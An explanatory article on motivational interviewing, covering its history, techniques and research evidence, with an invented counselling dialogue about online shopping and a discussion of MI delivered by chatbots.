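# Motivational interviewing by chatbot: changing what people want while respecting their autonomy

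## What motivational interviewing is and why it was given to chatbots

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing a habit. The counsellor asks questions, listens, and reflects back what the person says to help them voice their own reasons for changing. William Miller, an American psychologist, first described it in 1983 from his work with problem drinkers, and it has since spread to medicine, social work, corrections, education and sport. More recently, developers have built chatbots that use MI to address smoking, drinking, diet, exercise and vaccination. These chatbots raise the question of whether an AI can help a person want less of something, such as alcohol, or more of something, such as exercise, without deciding for them. Reducing craving is an old aim, notably in Buddhist ethics.

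### From problem drinkers to a general method

Miller came to the method through an unexpected result. At the University of New Mexico he was comparing behaviour therapies for drinking problems, and he had trained nine counsellors in both the behavioural techniques and empathic listening. Three supervisors observed the counsellors and ranked them by how much empathy they showed. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) reports that these rankings correlated at 0.82 with how well clients were doing with their drinking six months later. A correlation of that size accounts for about two thirds of the variation in outcomes. The share was still about half after twelve months and a quarter after twenty-four. The therapies themselves hardly differed in their results. The exact figure deserves little weight because there were only nine counsellors, though another researcher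 found a similar pattern among alcoholism counsellors in 1981.

In 1982 Miller took these data with him on a sabbatical at a clinic near Bergen, in Norway. Miller (2023) recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that the clinic's therapists played their most difficult clients and kept interrupting to ask why he had chosen a particular question, or why he had repeated one thing the client said and not another. Their questions brought out rules that he had been following without knowing it. He wrote up the rules and posted them to colleagues. One of them, a journal editor, insisted on publishing the rules, although Miller protested that he had no data. In the resulting article, *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers* (1983), Miller treats motivation as something that happens between two people, whereas others had seen it as a trait of the drinker. Addiction counsellors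 in the United States then mostly used confrontation to try to break down what they saw as the client's denial. Miller wanted the client, rather than the counsellor, to make the case for change.

Stephen Rollnick, a South African psychologist working in Wales, had been teaching the method based on that article when he met Miller in Sydney in 1989. He told Miller that he didn't know whether he was doing it right, and that Miller should write more about it. Together they wrote the first textbook on the method, published in 1991. Rollnick contributed the idea that the counsellor's job is to help resolve ambivalence, and he later took the method into general health care.

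Motivational interviewing (MI) takes much of its style from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded person-centred therapy. Rogers held that people become free to change when a counsellor offers them accurate empathy, genuineness and respect they do not have to earn. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, describes MI as an evolution of Rogers's approach that keeps most of its features.

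Unlike Rogers's approach, MI has a direction. A counsellor using MI listens for statements that favour change and responds in ways that draw out more of them. Miller and Rose therefore divide the method into a relational part, the empathy and the attitude behind it, and a technical part, the selective drawing out and reinforcing of talk in favour of change. The relational part alone would be close to what Rogers taught. The technical part makes MI a form of directional counselling, which steers towards one outcome, rather than neutral counselling, which explores both sides evenly.

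### What the method consists of

In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the opening chapter of their textbook's current fourth edition, Miller and Rollnick (2023) define MI loosely as a "particular way of talking with people about change and growth" that serves to strengthen the motivation and commitment they already have. The third edition's definition, quoted in Kraybill's (2025) training handout *Motivational Interviewing*, was more specific about when the method applies: "a person-centered counseling style for addressing the common problem of ambivalence about change". Neither definition specifies who chooses the change.

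Ambivalence means wanting to change and wanting to stay the same at once, and motivational interviewing works with how people express it in speech. Change talk is anything the person says in favour of changing the target behaviour (the habit or action under discussion), and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of leaving it as it is. Miller and Rollnick used to class sustain talk as "resistance", a word they now think unhelpful. People often express both together. *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (Lundahl and Burke, 2025) gives the example of a drinker who says that part of them wants to slow down because drinking is causing problems (change talk), and that another part really likes how it feels (sustain talk).

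Miller credits the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein with showing that change talk is several different things. Some of it prepares the ground:

- desire ("I'd like to cut down")
- ability ("I could manage weekdays")
- reasons ("I'd sleep better")
- need ("I have to do something about this")

Other statements are closer to action. They express commitment ("I will"), activation ("I'm willing to try") or steps already under way ("I got rid of the bottles"). Sustain talk takes the same forms, as when someone says that they enjoy drinking or could never stop. Miller treats the ratio of change talk to sustain talk as a working definition of ambivalence. Researchers can count these statements in a recording, and software developers can try to have a program sort them. But the ratio only measures what people say, and Lundahl and Burke note that clients who feel pushed sometimes feign agreement, which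 sounds like change talk, so that the counsellor will leave them alone.

A motivational interviewing conversation has four processes, which the 2023 edition renames tasks. Engaging is building a working relationship. Focusing is agreeing on what the conversation is about. Evoking, the central process, is drawing out the person's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. Planning is working out how to make the change. Brewer and Bristow's short practice guide, *Motivational Interviewing*, pairs each process with a question: may we travel together, where are we going, what makes the journey important to you, and how will you get there? The order is not strict, because goals shift and a counsellor who loses the client's trust has to go back to engaging.

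Focusing matters a good deal for chatbots. In a specialised clinic, the staff have largely settled the focus before the client sits down. Miller and Rollnick remark in *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, a set of answers to practitioners' questions, that when someone walks into a stop-smoking clinic, the staff's goals are no secret. A stop-smoking chatbot is in much the same position, because its operator, the company or institution that deploys it and sets its instructions, has chosen the target behaviour for every user in advance.

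The counsellor relies on four skills within the four processes. Open questions invite more than a yes or no. Affirmations name a strength or an effort. Kraybill distinguishes them from praise, which makes the counsellor a judge. "You kept going through a hard week" is an affirmation, while "I'm proud of you" is praise. Reflections are statements that return what the person said or seems to mean. If a client says, "I'm not sure I want to change my drinking", Brewer and Bristow's simple reflection is that the client is uncertain about it. A complex reflection adds a guess, such as that the client feels stuck between a rock and a hard place. Brewer and Bristow recommend about two reflections for every question. Summaries bring several things the person has said back to them together, and the counsellor has to choose which to include.

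### The spirit, and the changing list

In their early workshops Miller and Rollnick taught technique. Then they watched the trainees at work and saw them, in Miller's account, trying to hoodwink clients into changing. In 1995 they described the attitude that they thought they had failed to teach, and called it the spirit of the method. It now has four elements:

- Partnership: the counsellor knows about change, the client is the expert on their own life, and the conversation needs both.
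- Acceptance: the counsellor does not judge or shame, which is compatible with disagreeing.
- Compassion: the counsellor gives top priority to the client's well-being.
- Empowerment: the counsellor assumes that the client already has much of what they need, and actively supports their autonomy, meaning their ability to make their own choices.

Miller and Rollnick added compassion in 2013 because a practitioner can use some of the same techniques for selfish ends. In a note to the 2023 chapter, they say they were dismayed that a book describing MI was titled *Instant Influence: How to Get Anyone to Do Anything—FAST*.

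The spirit of motivational interviewing is awkward for anyone building software, because Miller and Rollnick place it in the helper's state of mind and heart and consider the techniques hollow without it. Two of their remarks make this less of a problem. They define compassion as an intention rather than a feeling such as sympathy, and they say that beginners need not embody the spirit before they start practising, though they expect beginners to grow into it. With a chatbot, the commitment to put the user first has to come at least partly from the operator.

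Their own account of the method has shifted over the four editions of the textbook:

| Edition | Subtitle | Main list | Spirit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Preparing People to Change Addictive Behavior | Five principles: express empathy, develop discrepancy, avoid argumentation, roll with resistance, support self-efficacy | No list yet |
| 2002 | Preparing People for Change | Four principles | Collaboration, evocation, autonomy |
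| 2013 | Helping People Change | Four processes: engaging, focusing, evoking, planning | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, evocation |
| 2023 | Helping People Change and Grow | The same four, now called tasks | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, empowerment |

Developing discrepancy meant bringing out the gap between how a person lives and what they care about, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can succeed. Autonomy had its own heading in 2002 and now comes under empowerment. Critics have complained that these changes make the method hard to test, since two trials of "motivational interviewing" twenty years apart may have tested rather different things. The complaint seems fair, and it also applies to chatbots, whose developers have to pick a version.

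### Two kinds of wanting

"Wanting less" is ambiguous, and a philosophical distinction from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) helps clarify it. First-order desires are desires to do something, and second-order desires are desires about one's own desires. Someone who gets up from dinner wanting a cigarette has a first-order desire. If she wishes she didn't want it, she also has a second-order desire.

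Frankfurt then narrowed the idea to second-order volitions. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* summarises a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. So the smoker might wish the craving gone, or she might only wish that it no longer led her to smoke. She can get the second wish without the first if she gives up cigarettes but misses them every evening for years. Since change talk concerns the target behaviour, MI most directly strengthens her desire not to smoke, and whether the craving also fades is a separate empirical question.

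The distinction also matters for who decides. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, in the summary from MIT OpenCourseWare, wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and she sides with the second desire. A counsellor who helps her act on that desire is helping her do what she wants on reflection. Frankfurt contrasts her with an addict who has the same two desires and no preference between them. Both are ambivalent, and both could offer the same change talk when a counsellor asks for it. But a counsellor who steers the second addict towards abstinence is supplying a preference the addict did not have.

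### Why developers turned to chatbots

Counsellors are scarce and costly, and most people with a habit they might like to change never see one. Miller met this problem early, when he wanted to reach problem drinkers before they came to serious harm. He and his colleagues advertised a free "drinker's check-up" for anyone wondering whether alcohol was hurting them, with a thorough assessment followed by a talk about the results in the style of MI. Miller expected the check-up to send people into treatment, but in a randomised trial it did so no more than a waiting list. Instead, the drinkers cut down on their own, and those on the waiting list did the same after they had the check-up. If a short conversation can start a change that people then carry through by themselves, there is a strong case for making the conversation cheap. In the 2000s, other researchers had a computer deliver the check-up,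 and Miller reports that this version was also effective.

Training more counsellors is slow, and much of its effect soon fades. Brewer and Bristow, summarising a review of the studies, say that trainees get better at skills such as reflection after an initial course of at least ten hours, but return to their starting level within four months unless someone follows up. They also say that trainees never significantly reduce habits that go against the method, such as confronting clients. Individual feedback and coaching help considerably, but they take more expert time. Miller and Rollnick say that more practitioners believe they are doing MI than actually are. One of the two learned this from his own workshop, which participants praised highly, although recordings of their sessions showed almost no change.

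Software does not tire or slip back into old habits between training courses, and each extra conversation costs its operator very little. But Miller and Rollnick tell helpers to respond in the moment rather than follow a rehearsed routine or a manual, and the simplest chatbots follow a rehearsed routine. Scripted chatbots use only words that their developers wrote in advance. Hybrid chatbots combine prewritten passages with text from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce new text. Generative chatbots take all their words from a language model, so the user is the first person to read each sentence.

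## How the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons

Evoking works because people mostly answer the question they are asked. They tend to defend a habit when asked what they enjoy about it and complain about it when asked what bothers them. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* reports on 66 sessions in which therapists talked with people with schizophrenia about taking their medication. After a question about not taking it, the patient's next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time and change talk 8% of the time. After a question that covered both sides, it was sustain talk 19% of the time and change talk 36%. Affirmations, and reminders that the choice was the patient's, drew a neutral reply nine times out of ten.

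*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, a later analysis of clients who had both a mild intellectual disability and a substance use problem, reports similar results. Questions and reflections aimed at change drew change talk. But change talk followed the therapists' more general MI remarks 44 times, about as often as the 43 expected by chance. So therapists using MI steer clients mostly through what their questions and reflections are about, and a supportive manner alone does not seem to be enough.

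### From a focus to a plan

The counsellor and client first have to agree on a focus, because a statement counts as change talk only in relation to a target behaviour. "I want to enjoy my evenings" favours change if the target is solitary drinking, but may count against it if the target is going to the gym.

The counsellor asks open questions whose honest answers are reasons for change, such as "What worries you about it?" or "How would you like things to be in a year?" The question "Why haven't you stopped?" is also open, but an honest answer would list obstacles.

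Most replies contain something for and against change, and the counsellor reflects the part in favour. A complex reflection can also change the client's meaning a little. *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity* (Maagaard and Nielsen, 2025) gives an example from a Danish trial of alcohol treatment for people over 60. A retired workman, called Niklas in the paper, says he gets "moral hangovers" because he feels he has let others down. The therapist asks whether he feels he can't be the person he wants to be. He says yes, but repeats that he let some people down. She then suggests that it is important to him to change things so that he can be that person again, and he agrees. Niklas was talking about other people, and the therapist turned this into a statement about who he wants to be. She may well have been right, but she suggested the idea before he did.

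When the person gives a reason, the counsellor asks for details, such as an example, the last time it happened or what it was like. These details often lead to something the person values, and the counsellor can then compare the habit with that value. After hearing several reasons, the counsellor gathers them into what the Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* calls a collecting summary.

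Last, the counsellor asks a key question that leaves the decision to the person. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a stop-smoking chatbot that asks, "What do you think you'll decide to do?" This question is difficult to time. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how with autonomy support* (Resnicow and McMaster, 2012) calls the move from building motivation to planning a key challenge for practitioners. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) suggests waiting for a "tipping point" at which the person's arguments for change outweigh those against. If the counsellor asks for a plan while sustain talk is still strong, the person is likely to explain why no plan would work.

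### The kinds of change talk and the readiness ruler

Each kind of change talk has questions that tend to bring it out. For someone who shops online too much, they might go like this:

| Kind | A question that invites it | A reply that counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire | How would you like your evenings to be? | I wish I didn't reach for the phone |
| Ability | If you did decide to stop, how would you manage it? | I went without on holiday |
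| Reasons | What has it cost you? | I couldn't pay for the trip |
| Need | How urgent does this feel? | Something has to give |
| Activation | What would you be willing to try? | I'm prepared to try a week without it |
| Commitment | What do you intend to do? | I'll close the account tonight |
| Taking steps | What have you done already? | I unsubscribed from the emails |

A counsellor who has heard a person express plenty of desire and reasons to change knows why they might change, but has no evidence yet that they will. The strength of each statement matters too. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* describes a system devised by Amrhein, in which coders rate each statement from −5 to +5 according to how firmly it supports or opposes the change.

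Strong change talk can come from pressure rather than from a person's own values. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* raises this problem, using the theory's distinction between autonomous motivation, which comes from one's own values, and motivation that comes from pressure. A smoker who feels guilty about neglecting his health may say very firmly that he needs to stop. Coders would give the statement a high score, although it may express guilt more than autonomous motivation.

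Readiness rulers are a quick way to get change talk from someone who has offered little. The counsellor asks how important the change is on a scale from 0 to 10. If the person says 5, the counsellor asks, "Why a 5 and not a 2?" The only sensible answers are reasons why the change matters. The similar question "Why not an 8?" invites reasons why it doesn't matter more, which are sustain talk. The confidence ruler works the same way, but the answers are about the person's ability to change.

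### A conversation about shopping

Marta, an invented client, shops on her phone every evening and half wants to stop. The counsellor begins, "You mentioned the shopping earlier. Would you like to talk about that? What's been on your mind about it?" (*focusing, then an open question*). "I suppose so," she says. "It's the one hour of the day that's mine, and it's fun. Then the parcels turn up and I feel a bit sick" (*sustain talk, then a reason for change*).

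The counsellor could respond to either half of what Marta said, and responds to the part about the parcels by saying, "By the time it arrives, it's stopped being a treat" (*selective complex reflection*). "Half of it I don't even open," Marta says. "There's a jacket in the hall that's been in its bag since March" (*reason*). The counsellor asks, "What goes through your mind when you walk past it?" (*asking for elaboration*). Marta answers, "That it was ninety pounds, and I'd told my sister I couldn't afford the train at Easter" (*a more specific reason*).

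Marta has now mentioned someone she cares about, and the counsellor says, "You'd rather have been with her" (*complex reflection, linking to a value*). Marta replies, "I would. I want to be someone who turns up. I don't know that I could just stop, though. It's how I wind down" (*desire, then sustain talk about ability*).

At this point, most people would advise Marta to delete the apps, or to have a bath and read a book. The advice is sensible, but she would probably reply that she has deleted the apps before and reinstalled them by the weekend. The adviser would then be arguing for change while Marta argued against it.

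The counsellor asks instead, "From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to cut down?" (*importance ruler*). The client says, "Five, maybe" (*a rating, with no reason yet*). "Why a five and not a two?" (*evoking*). "A two would mean I didn't care about the money, and I do. I need some savings by the summer" (*need*). The counsellor says, "So there are the parcels you don't open, there's Easter with your sister, and you need some savings by the summer. What do you think you'll do?" (*collecting summary, then a key question*). "I'd be willing to take the apps off my phone on weeknights and see" (*activation*).

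Marta's last answer is not yet a commitment, and she has stopped mentioning her doubt about how she would wind down, though it remains unresolved. A careful counsellor would ask her to rate her confidence before going further, and any plan would need to include another way to wind down at that hour of the evening. The counsellor has not supplied any reasons for change. But the summary leaves out that the shopping is fun, and some critics regard such selection as manipulative.

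### Why saying it might matter

Miller and Rose propose that skilful counselling increases change talk (and reduces sustain talk), and that this talk then leads to change. The second step needs explaining, since people say many things they never act on. According to the review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a central idea in MI is that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

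The usual explanation for this is self-perception theory, which the American psychologist Daryl Bem developed around 1970. Bem held that people often have no clear inner sense of their own attitudes, and that they then infer them much as an onlooker would, from what they say and do. Ambivalent people are unsure in this way. If Marta hears herself give three reasons for cutting down, and nobody has pushed her, she has grounds to conclude that she cares about cutting down.

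The explanation depends on the absence of pressure. If Marta agreed under pressure, an onlooker would attribute her words to the pressure, and so would she. On this account, a counsellor has a practical reason as well as an ethical one to leave people free. Confrontation could backfire for the same reason, because a person provoked into defending a habit hears herself defend it.

Researchers can also test the theory. If hearing themselves argue for change leads people to change, then those who produce more change talk should, other things being equal, change more.

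### Whether counsellors change what people say

The cleanest evidence on this comes from an experiment in *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010). Nine graduate students in clinical psychology talked with 47 undergraduates who were concerned about their own drinking. For part of each conversation, the clinicians tried to evoke change talk and responded to it when it came. They alternated this with a functional analysis, which explores what leads up to drinking and what follows from it, and during which they gave change talk no special response. Change talk made up a larger share of what the undergraduates said when the clinicians were trying to evoke it, by 1.19 standard deviations, a large difference. Each undergraduate was compared with themselves, so the result can't be due to some arriving more motivated than others. It doesn't show whether they drank less afterwards.

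Recordings of ordinary sessions show a much weaker effect. Magill, Gaume and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, pooled 12 studies with 1,004 clients and found a correlation of 0.26 between MI skills and change talk. The correlation was 0.52 in studies that compared totals for whole sessions, but only 0.09 in studies that tracked which statement followed which. Part of the difference is presumably because longer sessions contain more MI skills and more change talk, which raises the correlation between totals.

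In the 2018 meta-analysis, which covered 36 studies and 3,025 clients, MI skills correlated with change talk at 0.55. They also correlated with sustain talk, at 0.40, which the theory did not predict. Magill and colleagues think that session length explains some of this and that the rest is real, because a counsellor who explores ambivalence will hear both sides of it. When they compared proportions instead of totals, sessions with a higher share of MI-consistent skills had a higher share of change talk, with a correlation of 0.11. The proportion of complex reflections had an even smaller association, 0.05, and the ratio of reflections to questions, which trainers consider fairly important, had no detectable association.

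The experiment and the recordings gave different results, but they probably don't contradict each other. Glynn and Moyers compared evoking with deliberately not evoking. In the recorded trials, nearly all the counsellors were evoking, under supervision, and small differences between competent counsellors are unlikely to matter much.

### Whether what people say predicts what they do

Interest in this question grew quickly after Amrhein, Miller and colleagues published *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes* in 2003. They coded videotaped interviews with 84 people who used drugs, rating how often and how strongly each person expressed desire, ability, need, reasons, readiness and commitment. They then followed the clients for a year and grouped them by how many days they stayed abstinent. Some were abstinent most of the time from the start,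 some improved and stayed improved, and some struggled throughout.

These groups differed in how strongly they committed to change. The strength of people's commitment while discussing a plan for change predicted how much they later abstained. Statements of desire, ability, need and reasons predicted the strength of commitment, but commitment was the better predictor of abstinence. Amrhein and colleagues concluded that the other kinds of statement probably influence abstinence through commitment. Clients who had been dishonest on a checklist about their drug use sounded like the strugglers, so they may have been more truthful when speaking than on the checklist.

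Later studies did not always find the same thing. Baer and colleagues, whose findings the review of brief alcohol interventions summarises, analysed 54 interviews with homeless adolescents and found no association between commitment language and outcome. Stated reasons for change were associated with larger reductions in substance use one month later. Statements that they did not want to change, or could not, strongly predicted less abstinence at one and three months, even though the adolescents made fewer than one such statement every five minutes.

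The two meta-analyses found much the same pattern. In the last three rows of the table below, a positive correlation means a better outcome. (The 2018 paper measures risky behaviour, so its own signs run the other way.)

| Association | 2014 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI skills with change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MI skills with sustain talk | 0.10, not significant | 0.40 |
| Confronting, warning or unasked-for advice with sustain talk | 0.07 | 0.16 |
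| Amount of change talk with outcome | 0.06, not significant | about 0 |
| Amount of sustain talk with outcome | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Balance of change talk and sustain talk with outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Sustain talk (what a person says against changing) predicts outcomes better than change talk (what they say in favour of it). The amount of change talk does not reliably predict outcomes unless it is compared with the amount of sustain talk. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports a consistent result from a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, where better drinking outcomes were associated with less sustain talk but not with more change talk.

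Romano and Peters (2016) read the evidence more favourably in *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing*, a review of 37 studies which found that talk in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. But they relied on what the studies had reported, and researchers tend to leave out results that show no effect. For the 2018 meta-analysis, Magill and colleagues asked the original researchers for their data and got it for 34 of 36 samples, so their figures are more reliable.

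These findings don't fit the simple version of the self-perception account, which predicts that more change talk should bring more change. The account could still hold if people weigh everything they hear themselves say, so that sustain talk cancels change talk. The results for the balance between the two are compatible with that, but they are just as compatible with sustain talk being a sign that someone is unlikely to change, with no effect of its own. Miller himself raises this objection in *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, suggesting that these studies may show only that motivated clients get better and unmotivated ones don't. Glynn and Moyers's experiment partly answers the objection by showing that counsellors can shift the balance of talk, but no comparable experiment shows that shifting the balance changes the behaviour.

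The associations are also small. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. Multiplying the effect of skill on the balance of talk (0.11) by the effect of the balance of talk on outcome (0.16) gives about 0.02, which is close to zero. This rough calculation probably understates the effect because the counsellors were so alike. Still, Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies. Of their 40 samples, 34 concerned alcohol or other drugs, so there is even less evidence on diet, exercise or shopping.

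### A theory, or only good listening?

Critics have long complained that MI has no theory behind it. Its developers watched what seemed to help, wrote it down, and looked for explanations afterwards. Miller and other defenders agree that MI developed this way but doubt that this is a fault. They point out that Carl Rogers worked the same way, and that doctors have used effective medicines for years before anyone knew how they worked. But they concede that a good theory would tell practitioners when to use MI and how to teach it.

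The lack of a settled account becomes clear when people try to write the method down. One early meta-analysis found smaller effects in trials where counsellors followed a manual. In another trial, Miller wrote the manual himself and trained and supervised the therapists, but the treatment made no difference to clients' outcomes. Either the manuals left out something important or following them made counsellors less effective.

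A more damaging criticism is that MI consists of "common factors", the qualities that good therapists share whatever their school. Its defenders accept much of this. Miller and Theresa Moyers, a colleague at New Mexico, reviewed 70 years of research on therapists whose clients do better than their peers' clients, and identified eight skills: accurate empathy, acceptance, positive regard, genuineness, focus, hope, evocation, and offering information and advice. MI had taught seven of them from the beginning, and the 2023 textbook added genuineness. The defenders reply that these skills are "common" only in that they don't belong to any one school. They argue that many therapists lack the skills, so a method that reliably taught them would be worth having.

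They also say that MI goes beyond good listening by responding selectively to change talk. Three trials have tested this by comparing full MI with a version in which the counsellor listened empathically but did not try to evoke change talk. Sellman and colleagues found more change with full MI in 2001. Morgenstern and colleagues found faster change with full MI in 2012, but in 2017 they found no difference after eight weeks. These trials are the best test so far of the whole chain from evoking change talk to changing behaviour, because they vary the evoking and measure the behaviour. Two of the three favoured full MI, which is encouraging but not decisive.

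Among Miller's nine counsellors, the better listeners got better results, as one would expect if MI were only good listening. In the 2018 meta-analysis, however, the correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.04 and not significant, and the figure for the spirit of MI was the same. Empathy may still matter, because almost all the counsellors in these trials scored well for it, since researchers had picked, trained and monitored them, and an analysis can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies.

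Borsari and colleagues are encouraged that the technical component has the most support, because developers can readily translate that part into a chatbot. But all those technical results come from sessions in which the listener was a person, usually one with good empathy scores.

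## How the counsellor responds to resistance

Marta ended her first conversation willing to take the shopping apps off her phone on weeknights, but with no other way to wind down. Suppose she comes back a week later and says, "I put them back on Wednesday. I can't just sit there all evening, and it's the only thing that switches my head off." Counsellors used to call this resistance, and in addiction treatment many of them responded by confronting the client. White and Miller (2007), in *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, quote a newspaper report from January 1983 about a company executive. The organisers of a surprise meeting surrounded him with critical colleagues and threatened to fire him if he didn't get help. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the medical director told him to shut up: "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say."

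Miller's first article on MI appeared the same year and recommended more or less the opposite. The counsellor acknowledges the person's doubts instead of arguing with them, and carries on from there. The 1991 textbook called this "rolling with resistance". The reasoning is that an ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides, so a counsellor who takes one side leaves them to defend the other. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a chapter in the US government's guidance on treating addiction, warns counsellors about the "righting reflex", the urge to direct the person towards a change.

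### Sustain talk and discord

In the 2013 edition Miller and Rollnick dropped the word "resistance", partly because it puts the blame on the client. Lundahl and Burke describe how one of them defended a report he had written, and his supervisor told him he was being resistant. Disagreeing would have confirmed the charge, but by saying nothing, as he did, he would seem to accept it.

The other reason was that the word "resistance" covered two different problems. Sustain talk is about the change itself, like Marta's doubts about quiet evenings, which she would have whoever she was talking to. Discord is friction with the counsellor, as when she says, "You sound just like my sister." Lundahl and Burke point out that discord also distracts people from their own situation, because they start thinking about what is wrong with the counsellor.

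The counsellor acknowledges sustain talk without arguing or giving the client much encouragement to continue. When there is discord, the counsellor changes approach, usually by listening more carefully and repairing the relationship before returning to the subject. SAMHSA gives an invented example of how quickly sustain talk can lead to discord. A client who has been talking openly about his drinking adds that he doesn't think he's an alcoholic. If the counsellor proposes an assessment to find out, the client says he didn't come for that and counselling won't help him. His first remark was sustain talk at most, and the counsellor's reply produced the discord.

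A client who says "I'm not giving it up" may be objecting to giving up the shopping or to being told what to do, and the counsellor has to judge which from what came just before.

### Ways of replying

A counsellor might answer Marta's remark about Wednesday with one of the replies below. The reply that shifts the focus is suitable if she has begun to sound irritated.

| Response | What the counsellor might say | Purpose |
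| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reflection | "You need something that switches your head off." | To show that the counsellor has heard, and let her go on |
| Amplified reflection | "So nothing else could ever help you relax." | To prompt her to disagree |
| Double-sided reflection | "The shopping helps you switch off, and you want some savings by the summer." | To acknowledge both sides |
| Reframing | "You managed until Wednesday, and now you know which hour is the hard one." | To give the same facts another meaning |
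| Shifting focus | "Let's leave the apps alone for now. How has your week been?" | To get away from a point of friction |
| Stating that the choice is hers | "It's up to you whether you change this." | To remove any sense of pressure |
| Asking permission | "I know a few things other people have tried. Would you like to hear them?" | To offer information without imposing it |

SAMHSA advises counsellors to join the halves of a double-sided reflection with "and" and to put the change talk second. Lundahl and Burke recommend the same order, reasoning that people tend to respond to whatever they heard last, but they offer this as clinical wisdom and suggest that counsellors try it out.

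Reframing can go well beyond what the person said. Niklas, the retired workman in the Danish alcohol trial, had sought treatment because his daughter got him to and joined the study because another therapist suggested it. His new therapist described him as very keen for science to benefit from his experiences. "Yes, yes," he said. Maagaard and Nielsen observe that she was recasting a man who reacts to circumstances as one who reflects and decides. That may have done him good, but the description was flattering and easy to agree with.

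Asking permission is part of a routine that Lundahl and Burke call Ask–Offer–Ask. The counsellor finds out what the person already knows, offers something new if they want it, and asks what they make of it. Lundahl and Burke suggest spending about 80% of the time on the first question, but admit that nobody has tested this. Child welfare workers trained by one of the two consistently rated asking permission as the most helpful skill they had learned.

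### Reactance, and what confrontation does

The usual explanation for why people push back is psychological reactance, a theory the American psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. Pascual, Salanova and colleagues explain in *Does "chaining" always work towards compliance gaining?* that a threat to someone's freedom puts them in an unpleasant state that motivates them to restore that freedom, and the easiest way to do so is often to refuse. Marta might therefore defend her shopping after a lecture even if she agreed with every word. Reactance explains why arguing with people draws out sustain talk, while self-perception theory addresses whether that talk then does any harm.

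In the classic paper on this, *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* (1985), Patterson and Forgatch coded videotapes of therapy sessions. They found that clients were more likely to be uncooperative after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely after the therapist supported them or helped the conversation along. This could mean that therapists teach and confront when clients are already resisting. So in a second study, therapists deliberately alternated between a directive and a reflective style, using each twice with the same client (an ABAB design). According to Miller and Rose, resistance went up and down in step with these switches. The finding about teaching matters because much health advice is teaching.

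Later results were mixed. Reynolds (1998), in *Empirical studies of noncompliance to behavioral therapy*, followed six mothers through six sessions each of parent training. The mothers were more likely to be uncooperative immediately after the therapist was supportive than after the therapist was directive, the reverse of what Patterson and Forgatch found. Over whole sessions, though, more support was associated with less noncompliance, and more direction with less homework done. The therapists also tended to respond to noncompliance with support, so supportive remarks may have been more common when the mothers were already uncooperative. Reynolds also randomly assigned undergraduates to a directive or a supportive lesson in muscle relaxation. Students given the supportive lesson reported practising more at home, but there was no detectable difference in how cooperative the two groups were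 during the lesson.

For drinking, the main study is Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to receive a two-session version of the drinker's check-up immediately in a confrontational style, immediately in a client-centred style, or after a wait. The same counsellors used both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged their resistance. According to Miller and Rose, clients counselled in the client-centred style voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

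Overall, the drinkers had cut down by 57% within six weeks, and they were still drinking that much less a year later. The counsellor's style made no difference to the reduction. However, the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year, with a correlation of 0.65.

People often cite the correlation without the null result, although the null result is the one of the two that comes from random assignment. The correlation may have arisen because clients who were determined to go on drinking argued more and so drew more confrontation. Confrontation was also the only one of several coded counsellor behaviours that predicted drinking, and picking out the largest of several correlations in a small sample tends to exaggerate it. But the trial had only 42 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the styles. It gives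 good evidence that confrontation makes people argue back, but only suggestive evidence that it makes them drink more.

### Telling people they are free to refuse

If reactance is the problem, reminding people of their freedom should reduce it. Social psychologists have tested this idea, though mostly on strangers in the street and for a different purpose. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, had assistants ask people for money, sometimes adding that they were free to accept or refuse. People who heard this were more likely to give. In 2013 Christopher Carpenter, a communication researcher, pooled 42 studies of the technique with over 22,000 participants. He found that it about doubled the chance that people would agree, according to the summary in *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

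In one experiment, described by Irrational Labs, a behavioural science company, a man at a post office asked customers to hold a box with a huge live spider in it while he fetched a parcel. 37% agreed when he simply asked, and 58% when he added that they were free to refuse. Most studies of this technique came from two researchers in France, and some contained reporting errors, so Farley, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Free to Say No*, tried it on an American campus. When told they were free to refuse, 76% of people agreed to fill in a questionnaire and 95% agreed to lend a stranger their phone, compared with 45% for each request without the phrase.

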